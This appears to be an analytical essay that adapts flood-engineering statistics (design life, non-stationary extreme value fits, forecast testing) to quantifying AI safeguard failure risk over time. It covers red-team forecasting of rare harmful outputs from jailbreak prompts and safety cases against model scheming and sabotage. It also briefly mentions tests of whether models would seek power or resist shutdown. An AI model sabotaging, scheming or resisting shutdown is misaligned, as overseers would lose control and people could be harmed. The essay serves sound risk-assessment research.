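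Engineers can convert an existing annual risk standard into one that covers a fixed period. Raillard, Poppeschi and colleagues (2026), in *Non-stationary GEV models for estimating design sea-states in a changing climate*, do this for offshore wind farms along the French coast. A farm designed for a 1% annual chance of failure has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years in a constant climate. They calculate the design wave height that gives the same 74% chance in a changing climate.

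These methods still appear mostly in research papers rather than in practice. Raillard and colleagues present their calculation as new, 13 years after Rootzén and Katz's work, and say that design studies still widely use the 100-year value. Cheng and colleagues use design life levels, which apply to a dated period, but assume that conditions stay roughly constant over that period, so they don't account for changing risk. Rootzén and Katz expected legal and political systems to slow the adoption of these methods.

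### The same arithmetic for an AI safeguard

This example applies these measures to the imaginary company with the free chatbot, using invented numbers that later sections reuse. A serious safeguard failure means a user gets serious help with a cyberattack and the company's staff do not stop it in time. The hazard rate is 0.1% in the first month.

In one version of the future the rate stays at 0.1%. In the other it doubles every six months, as attackers improve and more people use the product, so that the rate in month t is

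p_t = 0.1% × 2^((t − 1)/6)

| Measure | Rate stays at 0.1% | Rate doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure in 12 months | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 24 months | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Expected number of failures in 24 months | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| Chance in the worst of the 24 months | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Expected wait for the first failure | 1,000 months | 37 months if the doubling continues, 85 if it stops after month 24 |

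Both versions start from the same rate, so a company that measured it perfectly in the first month could not tell which version it faced. If the board heard only that such a failure comes once in 1,000 months, it would probably expect 83 years without one, but if the rate doubles steadily, the average wait is about three years.

The length of the period matters much more when the risk grows. Extending the period from one year to two roughly doubles the total risk with a constant rate, but makes it nearly five times as large with a doubling rate, because about four-fifths of the two-year risk then falls in the second year. If the risk grows because attackers improve, whether or not the company has launched, a launch postponed by a year with unchanged safeguards has a 9.4% chance of failure in its first 12 months.

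A dike engineer does this calculation in reverse, starting with an acceptable chance of failure and working out how high the dike must be. The company could try to do the same. To hold the two-year total at 2.4% while the rate doubles every six months, it would need safeguards that keep the starting rate to about 0.02% a month, a fifth of the original. But no developer has a curve relating a safeguard's strength to its chance of failure, like the one the water-level distribution provides for a dike's height. Developers will therefore mostly have to work forwards, estimating the chance of failure with their existing safeguards and comparing it with the acceptance threshold. If the chance is too high, the company can strengthen the safeguards, restrict access or shorten the period.

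Unlike dike builders, AI developers can adjust a hosted model every day. For risks that people manage over time, such as the water level behind a dam, Rootzén and Katz suggest a separate plot that fixes the yearly chance of exceeding a level and shows how that level changes. A company that runs its own model resembles a dam operator and could hold itself to a constant monthly risk, as long as it notices changes and acts on them. A company that publishes its model's weights is more like a dike builder who can never return to the site. It cannot withdraw the copies, so it should consider the whole period in which people are likely to run them.

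### How AI developers now write their thresholds

Most developers state their thresholds as capabilities. For example, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, with stronger protections, and planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first.

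*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as a proxy for risk. Relying on one in effect assumes stationarity, meaning that a model with the capability is as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026. But the same model may do more harm in 2028 if it has ten times as many users, or less if defenders have repaired the flaws it could find. An author who relies on a capability threshold should therefore list stationarity among the conditions.

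Some thresholds specify the severity of a harm but not its probability. OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) objects that these figures help define the capability levels but come with no probability. Without one, the board can't tell what probability of such harm the company would accept.

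Anthropic rates risks in words. In February 2026 it judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be "very low but not negligible", and the risk that they would help create new chemical or biological weapons to be low, with substantial uncertainty. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic deserves credit for raising the rating in public, but readers cannot tell whether the risk had grown by half or tenfold, or how much further it could grow before the rating changed again.

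Anthropic announced in February that its risk reports would "quantify risk". The first report gives a 50% rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe as an example of a very large increase, but the example does not include a starting likelihood. A 50% rise would add 0.05 percentage points to a likelihood of 0.1%, and five points to a likelihood of 10%.

Anthropic has also changed what it promises in the policy behind these reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, set out the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, developers should make a "strong argument" that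 their models will not cause particular catastrophes, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

Many developers also judge marginal risk, which is how much risk their model adds compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is whatever competitors currently offer, the marginal risk of one more model falls as other companies release more dangerous models, even though the total risk rises. A baseline fixed at a particular date avoids this. For the threshold on new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and other developers could easily do the same.

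Few thresholds include the period they apply to. Anthropic gives each risk report a coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and publishes a new report every three to six months. The coverage date establishes which models and safeguards the report describes, but not how long the rating should hold. The publishing schedule suggests up to six months, and Anthropic could state that. Google's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme also lacked a justified period of validity, which its reviewers criticized.

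Researchers' proposals are better, but they still lack dates. Buhl and colleagues give an example with an annual limit of one in ten million, which reads most naturally as a cap on every year and so corresponds to the minimax measure. Clymer and colleagues suggest a limit of 0.1% on the total risk over a whole deployment, which corresponds to the design life measure. The annual cap could apply for one year or for twenty, and a deployment ends only when the company decides to end it.

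### Whether catastrophic AI risk can have a number

The discussion so far assumes that an author can put a probability on failure, which many people who work on AI risk doubt. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to explain why the usual engineering method is a poor fit for AI risk.

That method became prominent with a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. Engineers drew fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. They also drew event trees, which start from an initial fault, such as a loss of coolant, and show what happens as each safety system works or fails. They gave every branch a probability and combined the probabilities to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

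The trees are only as good as the list of things that can go wrong. Engineers can write a fairly good list for a reactor, which has known parts and one purpose. A language model can be given almost any task, nobody fully understands how it reaches its answers, and its mistakes can look like good work. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and experts disagree about which scenarios are possible and how likely each one is. A precise figure might even do harm if a board that sees "0.03%" stops asking about routes to disaster that nobody listed.

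Anthropic takes a similar position. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for arguments. It admits that, as a result, developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment.

Supporters of stating a number reply that approving a model involves a judgement about likelihood either way. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a threshold based on tests can contain a tolerance for risk without stating it. Whoever approves a model just below such a threshold has accepted some chance of disaster, but if that chance is unstated, nobody else can check whether they would accept the same chance next year. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant" because their meaning can shift as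 models improve. This seems right, and it matters most for safety cases that have to last.

Assessors can also choose something between a single figure and a single word. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that places each risk in a band and records the assumptions behind it. A Bayesian network instead breaks an attack into steps and makes the chance of each step depend on the steps before it. Assessors can then revise the result when a new test or incident changes one of the steps. However, experts have to supply many of the values and often find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. Neither method accounts for a route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

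Flood engineers face these difficulties too, but they publish an estimate with its error because builders need a height to build to. Rootzén and Katz estimated a design life level of 121 mm for daily winter rainfall in Manjimup, Western Australia, from about 75 years of records, with a standard error of 36 mm. That error doesn't account for the possibility that they chose the wrong kind of trend, which they thought was hard to quantify. They had no general rule for it and recommended serious judgement alongside the calculation.

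Their practice also suggests which event to put a number on. The 5% for the dike is the chance that the water rises above 11.5 metres, and how many people would drown is a separate question. An AI developer could likewise put its number on a defined safeguard failure, as the illustration does, and argue in words about how likely that failure is to lead to a catastrophe. Testers can count how often attacks get past a safeguard, which nobody can usefully do for catastrophes. This is a proposal, and it suits misuse better than risks such as sabotage by a model, where the failure may be hard to define or even to notice.

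Someone who rejects all absolute risk figures can still calculate how growth affects the total risk. If a risk doubles every six months, its two-year total is about five times what it would be at a constant rate, whether it starts at 0.1% a month or 0.001%. A developer that will say only that its risk is "very low" can therefore still state how long that description is meant to hold, and how fast the risk would have to grow to make it wrong.

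The objection holds against a single probability for every kind of AI catastrophe, which no current method can support. It is much weaker against a dated limit on a defined failure. The imaginary company's limit might read: "From 1 January to 31 December 2027, the chance that any user gets serious help with a cyberattack by getting past our safeguards is at most 3%, and at most 0.5% in any one month." If the monthly chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every six months, the company stays within both limits in 2027, with a chance of 2.4% over the year and just under 0.4% in the worst month. It would exceed both limits if it continued through 2028 with the same safeguards.

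## Estimating a risk that changes

The dike and chatbot calculations treated the risk in each year or month as known. In practice, someone has to estimate it from past events, and if the risk is changing, each of those events happened under slightly different conditions. Hydrologists deal with this by fitting a curve whose parameters can change.

### Fitting a curve that moves

The imaginary dike's yearly maximum water levels followed a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution. Engineers use this family because, under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent measurements approximately follows one of three types of curve, whatever the individual measurements look like. The GEV covers all three, and its shape parameter ξ determines which one applies. If ξ is positive, floods far above the record remain plausible. If it is negative, water levels have a fixed upper limit.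 If it is zero, the result is the Gumbel curve, which lies between the other two.

To let conditions change, the engineer ties the location μ, and perhaps the scale σ, to a covariate z, a measured quantity used to explain how a risk changes:

μ_t = μ₀ + μ₁ z_t

σ_t = σ₀ + σ₁ z_t

If z is the number of years since the record began, μ₁ is the yearly rise in a typical maximum. For the imaginary dike, both slopes were 0.002 by assumption. For a real river, the engineer has to estimate four numbers and the shape from perhaps 50 to 100 yearly maxima. Engineers usually hold the shape constant because even a single value is hard to estimate.

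Engineers usually fit the curve by maximum likelihood. For any trial set of the five numbers, the curve gives a probability density for each maximum in the year it occurred. A computer multiplies these densities and adjusts the five numbers until the product is as large as possible. Setting both slopes to zero gives the ordinary stationary model, so engineers can test whether the slopes improve the fit by more than chance would.

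In *Hurricane Simulation and Nonstationary Extremal Analysis for a Changing Climate* (2021), Carney, Kantz and Nicol ran this test on the lowest air pressure in each of 642 long-lived Atlantic storms since 1851. If the distribution had not changed, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20. They got 15.6 for storms that reached land and 30.8 for the rest, which is strong evidence that it had changed.

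Many other sets of numbers fit almost as well as the best-fitting set. Sharma, Ghimire and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates*, therefore drew 90,000 plausible sets for river gauges in Nepal and calculated the flood level for each. At Arughat, where engineers are planning a very large dam, the most plausible set gave a 100-year river level of 6.9 metres, but the average over all the sets was 7.4 metres. The average is higher because the record is stronger evidence against very low values of the 100-year level than against very high ones.

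The Arughat record showed no significant change, so the estimate there used a stationary model. The Rabuwabazar record contained an abrupt shift, so Sharma and colleagues let the model's location parameter vary with an index of Indian Ocean temperatures. This raised the 100-year level by more than 1.5 metres, or 16%. The 90% range was wider than that increase, running from 9.5 to 13.0 metres under one choice of prior assumptions.

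The same averaging matters for the imaginary company, whose monthly risk starts at 0.1%. Suppose its staff think there is an 80% chance that the risk doubles every six months, a 10% chance that it stays constant and a 10% chance that it doubles every three months. The chance of at least one serious safeguard failure in two years is 11.6% if the risk doubles every six months, 2.4% if it stays constant and 65% if it doubles every three months. The weighted average is 16%, well above the 11.6% the company would report using only its best guess. About two-fifths of that 16% comes from the possibility that the risk doubles every three months, which the staff consider unlikely.

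Strigini (2025) makes a similar point about airliners. If 90% of new certified models have at most a one-in-ten-million chance of an accident per flight, but 10% have a one-in-a-hundred chance, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possibility that the certificate is wrong.

### Time or a cause

The simplest covariate is the date. It needs no extra data or forecasting, but it doesn't explain the trend, so it gives no reason to expect the trend to continue.

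USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025) compares time and climate variables as covariates at 153 gauges, each with at least 50 years of data and a significant trend or abrupt shift. The study uses the log-Pearson Type III curve instead of the GEV and estimates the changing average by linear regression, but the reasoning is the same.

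The flood record of the South Branch Two Rivers in Minnesota passes the statistical tests for both a gradual rise and a sudden jump in 1961. The estimated 1% flood for 2020 is 9,462 cubic feet per second if the rise was gradual, but 5,287 if there was a jump. A bridge designer needs evidence from outside the record to choose between these estimates. For the Wild Rice River in North Dakota, such evidence favors a jump, because rainfall, soil moisture and the season of the floods all shifted in the 1990s.

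An estimate can include this kind of evidence as a causal covariate, such as temperature, rainfall or, where a town is growing, the built-up area of the river basin. USGS left out built-up basins and tested yearly precipitation, temperature and snowfall as covariates. These explained 34% of the variation in peak flows on average, compared with 13% for time. But at 55 of the 153 gauges, none of the three was a plausible cause of the change.

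The engineer must also forecast the covariate. For the Boone River in Iowa, USGS considered three values for precipitation in 2020: the 27.8 inches that actually fell, the 34.0 inches on the trend line, and a median estimate of 35.8 inches. Each gives a different 1% flood. Since rainfall varies so much from year to year, none of them represents 2020 conditions on its own. USGS instead calculates the chance of a flood for every plausible amount of precipitation and averages the results, giving likely amounts more weight:

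P(flood above y) = ∫ P(flood above y | z) f(z) dz

Here f(z) is the probability density of the covariate in the year of interest. An engineer who used only the average rainfall would leave out the wet years, when large floods are most likely.

To get f(z) for 2020, USGS had to fit a trend in precipitation over time, so the method still depended on the date. The extra step also added uncertainty. The upper end of the 95% range was typically 55% above the estimate when the model used a climate covariate, 43% when it used time and 38% when it was stationary. The time and climate estimates were within 25% of each other at about three-quarters of the gauges where USGS could make both. So a causal covariate often changes the estimate for present conditions only a little. It is more useful when the cause may depart from its past trend, because the engineer can use a new forecast of the cause.

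For conditions several decades ahead, engineers have to rely on climate models. Raillard and colleagues used eight of them for their French offshore wind sites. They fitted a generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution to the highest waves of each month, with location and scale varying smoothly by month and year. Using monthly rather than yearly maxima gave them twelve times as much data and mostly narrower error ranges. In the western English Channel, the design wave height for a wind farm's lifetime rose from 7.4 metres in the climate of 1985–2014 to 8.0 metres in 2081–2100 with low emissions and 8.2 metres with very high emissions.

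The eight models differed by up to 3 metres in the Channel and the Atlantic, and by about 10 metres in the Mediterranean, so the choice of model could matter far more than the choice of emissions scenario. One model also shifted the seasons in a way that no known physical mechanism explains. Raillard and colleagues kept it because their paper was about the method, but an engineer designing a structure would have to decide whether to trust that model.

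### Covariates for an AI safeguard

An AI developer could try the same approach, replacing flood height with the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. The four covariates below are a proposal.

| Covariate | How it could raise the risk | Data a developer can get | What the data leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index, a single score that combines many tests | Attackers use better models to find weaknesses, and a model that gives in offers more useful help | Benchmark scores for successive models | How the score relates to safeguard failures |
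| Inference budget, the computing power spent on each task | Attackers can afford more attempts and longer tasks | Usage and billing records, and tests at chosen budgets | What attackers spend on other companies' models |
| Traffic | More people make more attempts | Complete logs for a hosted model | Copies of downloadable models |
| Attacker effort | Attackers study the safeguard and share what works | Attempts per flagged account, and the hours that hired testers need | Attackers whom nobody detects |

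The best data is on traffic, and Epoch AI's figures on inference capacity provide an outside check on how fast it might grow. Attacker effort may well matter most, but it is the hardest to estimate because the data on it is the worst. A developer could track how many hours hired testers need to get past the safeguard, but this measures how hard the safeguard is to break and is little evidence of how hard attackers are trying.

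A fit also needs failure rates at several values of the covariate. Past data alone will rarely separate the effects of model capability, computing budgets and traffic, because all three have been rising together. A regression on a few years of such data could attribute a change in the failure rate to any of them.

Unlike hydrologists, who cannot rerun 1993 with twice the rain, developers can run experiments. A company can attack the same safeguard with budgets of $100, $1,000 and $10,000 and see how the success rate changes. It can also put several generations of models behind the same safeguard. These experiments would give a much better estimate of the slope than waiting for incidents. The company would still have to forecast next year's attack budgets, and attackers may raise them in response to a stronger safeguard. It is also uncertain whether such fits predict well, even for rivers.

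### From a thousand prompts to a hundred thousand

AI researchers have used extreme value theory to account for the difference in scale between testing and deployment. A developer may test a model on a thousand prompts before the public sends it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts the worst results in a large set of prompts from results on a much smaller set.

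Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that a model refuses once may still work on a later try. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each prompt's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory predicts that, for a broad class of distributions, the highest scores fall close to a straight line when each is plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts it takes to find a score that high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

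Suppose the worst of 100 prompts works once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A straight line in ψ means every tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two-thirds. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then work about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. But a developer who had collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly have seen no failures.

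To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with results from sets of 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. But across all set sizes, the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50.

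A simpler method that used all the scores instead of just the top ten did worse, with an average error of about 250-fold. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer in the whole deployment is harmful. They use the formula for a dike's design life, with prompts in place of years. With 1,000 test prompts, their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That is poor by the standards of flood engineering, but a developer who sees no failures and assumes there will be none could be wrong by much more.

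Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little computation. The forecasts did better on a smaller and more realistic test, which counted any answer containing a key piece of information. Their average error there was about 1.5-fold for the worst prompt. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, but a model's answers to such questions may be weak evidence of what it would do with real tools.

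All of these forecasts hold the model and the mix of prompts constant. The simulated attackers do not learn from refusals. The largest deployment in the main experiments was a thousand times the size of its test set, far short of billions of prompts. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that data from an early release can make the test prompts more realistic but cannot account for changes over time. Hydrologists would call this a stationary method because it estimates the worst of many draws from one distribution, as an engineer does when estimating a 500-year flood from 80 years of data. A safety-case author can use it to account for a larger number of prompts, but has to account for better attackers separately. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, which would reduce the problem by including recent prompts.

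### What a clean test record supports

Many safety tests end without a single failure. This does not show that the failure rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. If each run fails independently with probability q, the chance of 3,000 runs without a failure is

(1 − q)^3000

This equals 5% when q is about 0.1%, so 0.1% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The bound is approximately three divided by the number of runs. It is a rate per run, unlike the imaginary company's 0.1% hazard rate, which covers a whole month of use.

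The bound applies only on the date of the test. If the failure rate may double every six months, the bound is 0.4% a year later. To claim a rate of at most 0.1% at the end of that year, the developer would have needed 12,000 clean runs at the start. If the rate may double every three months, the bound reaches 1.6% after a year, and the developer would have needed 48,000 clean runs. The safety case has to support the assumed growth rate with evidence other than extra runs.

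Software engineers have studied the closely related problem of using a program in a new setting after it has run safely in another. They call the mix of demands on a program its operational profile. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) assume that each observation comes independently from a stable profile, but acknowledge that independence is at best an approximation. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) work out what an assessor can still claim when the profile in the tests differs from the one in use.

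A change in profile can weaken a clean record even if the model gets no worse at anything. Suppose 2,700 of the 3,000 clean runs were short conversations and 300 were long tasks, matching how people used the model. Later, long tasks grow to half of all use. In the worst case consistent with the tests, all the hidden failures are in the long tasks, where 300 clean runs only bound the failure rate at about 1%. The bound for the new mix is then 0.5%, five times the original 0.1%. A developer that expects this shift should test more long tasks now.

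Salako and Muhammad found that logs with too little detail about the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. An AI developer should log the task and attack type for every run, so it can recalculate the bound when the mix of tasks and attacks changes.

Assessors can sometimes reuse part of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states a few beliefs and derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. Here, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous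 than winter, because bad conditions are less common in summer.

The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 clean summer scenarios, the method supports 84.4% confidence in that claim. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises the confidence to about 90%, roughly the same as adding another 120 summer scenarios. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost no confidence, because the assessor is still unsure how winter compares with summer.

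The method depends on a good reason to think that the new conditions are no worse. A company could have such a reason if it restricted its chatbot to vetted customers. For a public chatbot, attackers are likely to improve, so the company would have to assume that conditions will get worse, and last year's clean record could be much weaker evidence than the winter driving.

Prior beliefs can also make a bound harder to reach. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao and colleagues (2020) calculate how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is as safe as a human driver. A standard calculation without prior beliefs gives 275 million. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million, but one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. Developers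 sometimes argue that a good design reduces the need for testing, which is fair if they have independent evidence that the design works. But all three figures assume a constant failure rate, even though a fleet could take years to drive those miles.

### More use and more failures per use

The number of failures in a month depends on how many times something could go wrong and how often it does:

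expected failures = number of attempts × failure rate per attempt

The number of attempts and the failure rate can grow for different reasons, and the expected number of failures is their product. If both double every 12 months, each is four times as high after two years, and the expected number of failures is 16 times as high. Expected failures therefore double every six months, like the imaginary company's risk. In general, if attempts double every T₁ months and the failure rate doubles every T₂ months, expected failures double every T₁T₂/(T₁ + T₂) months.

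If both doubled every six months, the company's risk would double every three months, and the company would have a 65% chance of a serious failure within two years. Its staff gave only a 10% chance to both doubling that fast, but this would take no more than use growing nearly as fast as the world's inference capacity and attackers improving at a similar pace.

A company needs to report both total failures and failures per million relevant conversations. The rate alone would miss growth in use, and the total alone would not show whether to limit access or repair the safeguard. The rate should cover only relevant conversations because ten times as many people asking for recipes does not mean ten times as many attempted cyberattacks. Failures may also cluster, because attackers share what works. The formula then still gives the right average number of failures, but the chance of at least one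 is lower than it would be if attempts were independent, and the first failure is more likely to be followed by others.

Carney and colleagues also separated the number of storms from their severity. They modelled the yearly count with a rate that grows exponentially, and the lowest air pressure with a GEV. Some researchers think that early records missed storms because there were fewer ships to see them, so part of the apparent increase in the count could come from better observation. Carney and colleagues answer that the increase continued after 1965, when ship coverage was fairly steady. Similarly, an AI company that improves its monitor will find more abuse even if abuse has not increased. To check whether it has, the company could keep running the old monitor on a sample of conversations.

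Aircraft regulators have long had to accept evidence that covers only a small part of a system's life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that flight tests can support a claim about the first six months of a small fleet, but not about every flight the aircraft type will ever make. If those six months pass safely, they support a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet.

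In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate a "confidence horizon" from a record without accidents. This horizon is the amount of future use for which the chance of an accident stays below a chosen limit. Safe use extends it, but a growing fleet uses it up faster.

Suppose the imaginary company's evidence supports 12 million conversations. At a constant million a month, the company reaches that limit in a year. If use starts at a million a month and doubles every six months, it reaches the limit during the eighth month. Bishop and colleagues assume that the failure rate per use stays constant. If the failure rate also doubles every six months, the company uses up the same allowance of risk early in the seventh month, and the months without failures before then are weaker evidence for extending the allowance.

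## Testing whether a forecast of change deserves trust

Engineers designing a bridge need to know how a river will behave in future years, but a trend fitted to its records describes only past ones. Hydrologists have argued about how to project future flows from those records since 2008, when Milly and co-authors declared stationarity dead. The argument eventually led to a large test that compared forecasts with later river flows, and AI developers can run the same kind of test on their own models.

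### Why a trend may mislead

Rivers go through wet and dry spells that last for decades, even where nothing is altering the climate or the land. Hydrologists call this long-term persistence. If a gauge starts recording in a dry spell and an engineer reads the record in a wet one, floods seem to be growing, although they may soon shrink again. Lins and Cohn (2011) argue in *Stationarity* that this persistence complicates statistical conclusions about rivers, which also depend on arbitrary choices about sampling.

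For n years of independent floods, the standard error of the average is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation from year to year. With persistence it is σ/n^(1 − H), where H measures the strength of the persistence and equals 0.5 when the years are independent. If H is 0.8, a century of records estimates the average only about as precisely as six independent years would. A test that assumes independence will therefore wrongly identify many long wet spells as trends.

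Lins and Cohn concluded that "humility may be more important than physics". Engineers know the flaws of a simple model and can allow for them, but they may not know how well a sophisticated model matches the river.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, object to how people use the word "stationarity", which they argue is a property of a model. A river changes all the time, and a model with constant statistics can describe those changes. An engineer who wants a model whose statistics change must specify how they depend on time and justify this with physical reasoning or other evidence that the data confirm, such as a record of how a town has grown.

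Montanari and Koutsoyiannis advise engineers who expect a change but cannot predict its course to keep the statistics constant over time and widen the distribution. Suppose floods vary around their average with a standard deviation of 4 units, and the error in the estimated average has a standard deviation of 3 units. The forecast then has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 units instead of 4, and this stays the same every year.

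A correct trend model is less biased than a stationary one, which assumes conditions don't change, but its estimates vary more because it has more parameters to estimate from the same data. This extra variation can make a design more expensive or less reliable. Poor projections behind the trend also increase the bias.

Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015), in *Stationarity is undead*, tested this concern on three published examples: Little Sugar Creek in North Carolina, the Red River of the North and Assunpink Creek in New Jersey. They added confidence intervals to the estimates and considered how much the results depended on the analyst's choice of model. When analysts choose the form of a trend by looking at the record, without a known mechanism, that choice adds uncertainty. The model may then predict extreme floods no better than a stationary one, and a wrong form can give physically inconsistent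 results. Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend keeping a stationary model in such cases, with error ranges that allow for persistence.

### The danger of missing a real trend

Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) accepted much of this in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*. They agreed that trend models add variance, that climate projections are uncertain, and that abandoning familiar tools for untested ones could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failure. They had never proposed relying on climate models alone.

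Their main disagreement is about what to conclude when a record shows no significant trend. Physics gives good reason to expect warming to change rivers, so engineers should worry about missing a real trend, which is easy to do. If the average flood rises over 50 years by half the year-to-year standard deviation, a standard test at the 5% level will detect the rise only about one time in six, even if the years are independent.

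Milly and colleagues also noted that some critics would allow for climate change by assuming more uncertainty in the future than in the past. That is already a non-stationary model by the usual definition, so the dispute is partly about words. The practical question is whether engineers should move their best estimate before the observed record makes a change unavoidable.

Whether a forecast of change deserves trust may depend on what causes the change. When people dam a river or build a town beside it, engineers can draw on what happened in other river basins and check their methods against past cases. They can't make the same comparison for climate change because there is no second Earth to observe. Milly and colleagues said they had not found a successor to stationarity and still considered finding one a major challenge.

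American flood records were also inconclusive. *A perspective on nonstationarity and water management* (Hirsch, 2011) found strong clusters of rising floods and a strong cluster of falling floods. Hirsch, who had co-written the 2008 article, recommended repeating the analysis as the records grow.

### A test on 1,250 rivers

Trend models often fit past floods better than stationary models do, but that is a poor test, because extra parameters make it easier to fit any record. Luke and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, instead tested predictions. They took 1,250 American records of yearly maximum flow and split each in half. They fitted log-Pearson Type III curves to the first half, then compared three forecasts with the floods in the second half:

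- **Stationary:** the curve's parameters are constant throughout.
- **Extrapolated:** the trend from the first half continues through the second.
- **Updated stationary:** the trend gives the parameters at the end of the first half, which then stay constant.

The stationary forecast did best overall, and the extrapolated forecast rarely did best. But where physical changes in the river basin, such as those caused by human activity, had affected floods in the first half, the updated stationary forecast was strongly preferred to the other two. Luke and colleagues recommend it for estimating current flood risk in such basins.

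Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) had already suggested a similar approach in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*. Even when a known cause such as urbanisation explains past changes, they would adjust the old observations to represent future conditions and then treat the future as stationary.

A simplified calculation helps explain the result. Suppose the average flood rises steadily by a total of D over a record of n independent years, and then continues to rise at the same rate. Let s = σ/√n be the standard error of the record's plain average. The engineer wants to forecast the average flood halfway through the next n years.

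| Forecast | Bias | Standard error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | D | s | D² + s² |
| Updated stationary | D/2 | 2s | D²/4 + 4s² |
| Extrapolated | 0 | 3.6s | 13s² |

The stationary forecast has the smallest expected error if D is less than 2s, the updated stationary forecast if D is between 2s and 6s, and the extrapolated forecast if D is more than 6s. With 50 years of data, extrapolation is therefore best only if the average has risen by more than about 0.85 standard deviations.

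The engineer has to estimate D from the same record, with a standard error of about 3.5s. That is nearly as wide as the whole range in which updating is best, so the engineer often can't tell from the data alone which forecast to use. A known cause helps because it is separate evidence that the change is real. If the cause stops acting when the record ends, as when a town has no more land to build on, updating is better than extrapolating however large D is.

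### Methods and official guidance

Nobody knows the true 100-year flood for a real river, so tests on real records can only compare forecasts with the floods that happened to occur. Hecht, Barth and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows*, avoided this problem by generating artificial records that resembled those of American rivers. They compared five ways of updating estimates of the 10-year and 100-year floods. One assumed no change over time, one let only the typical flood change, and two let the variability change as well. The fifth, quantile regression, estimates a chosen flood level directly without assuming a particular probability distribution.

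No method was best everywhere. Quantile regression did especially well on records with strong negative skew, where the unusual years are mostly low ones, and especially badly on those with strong positive skew. Hecht and colleagues concluded that engineers need more flexibility in adjusting design floods, and singled out positive skew and increasing variability as difficult conditions for trend models. AI incidents may well have both, with many small harms and a few very large ones, so a method that works for average test scores could do badly on the worst cases.

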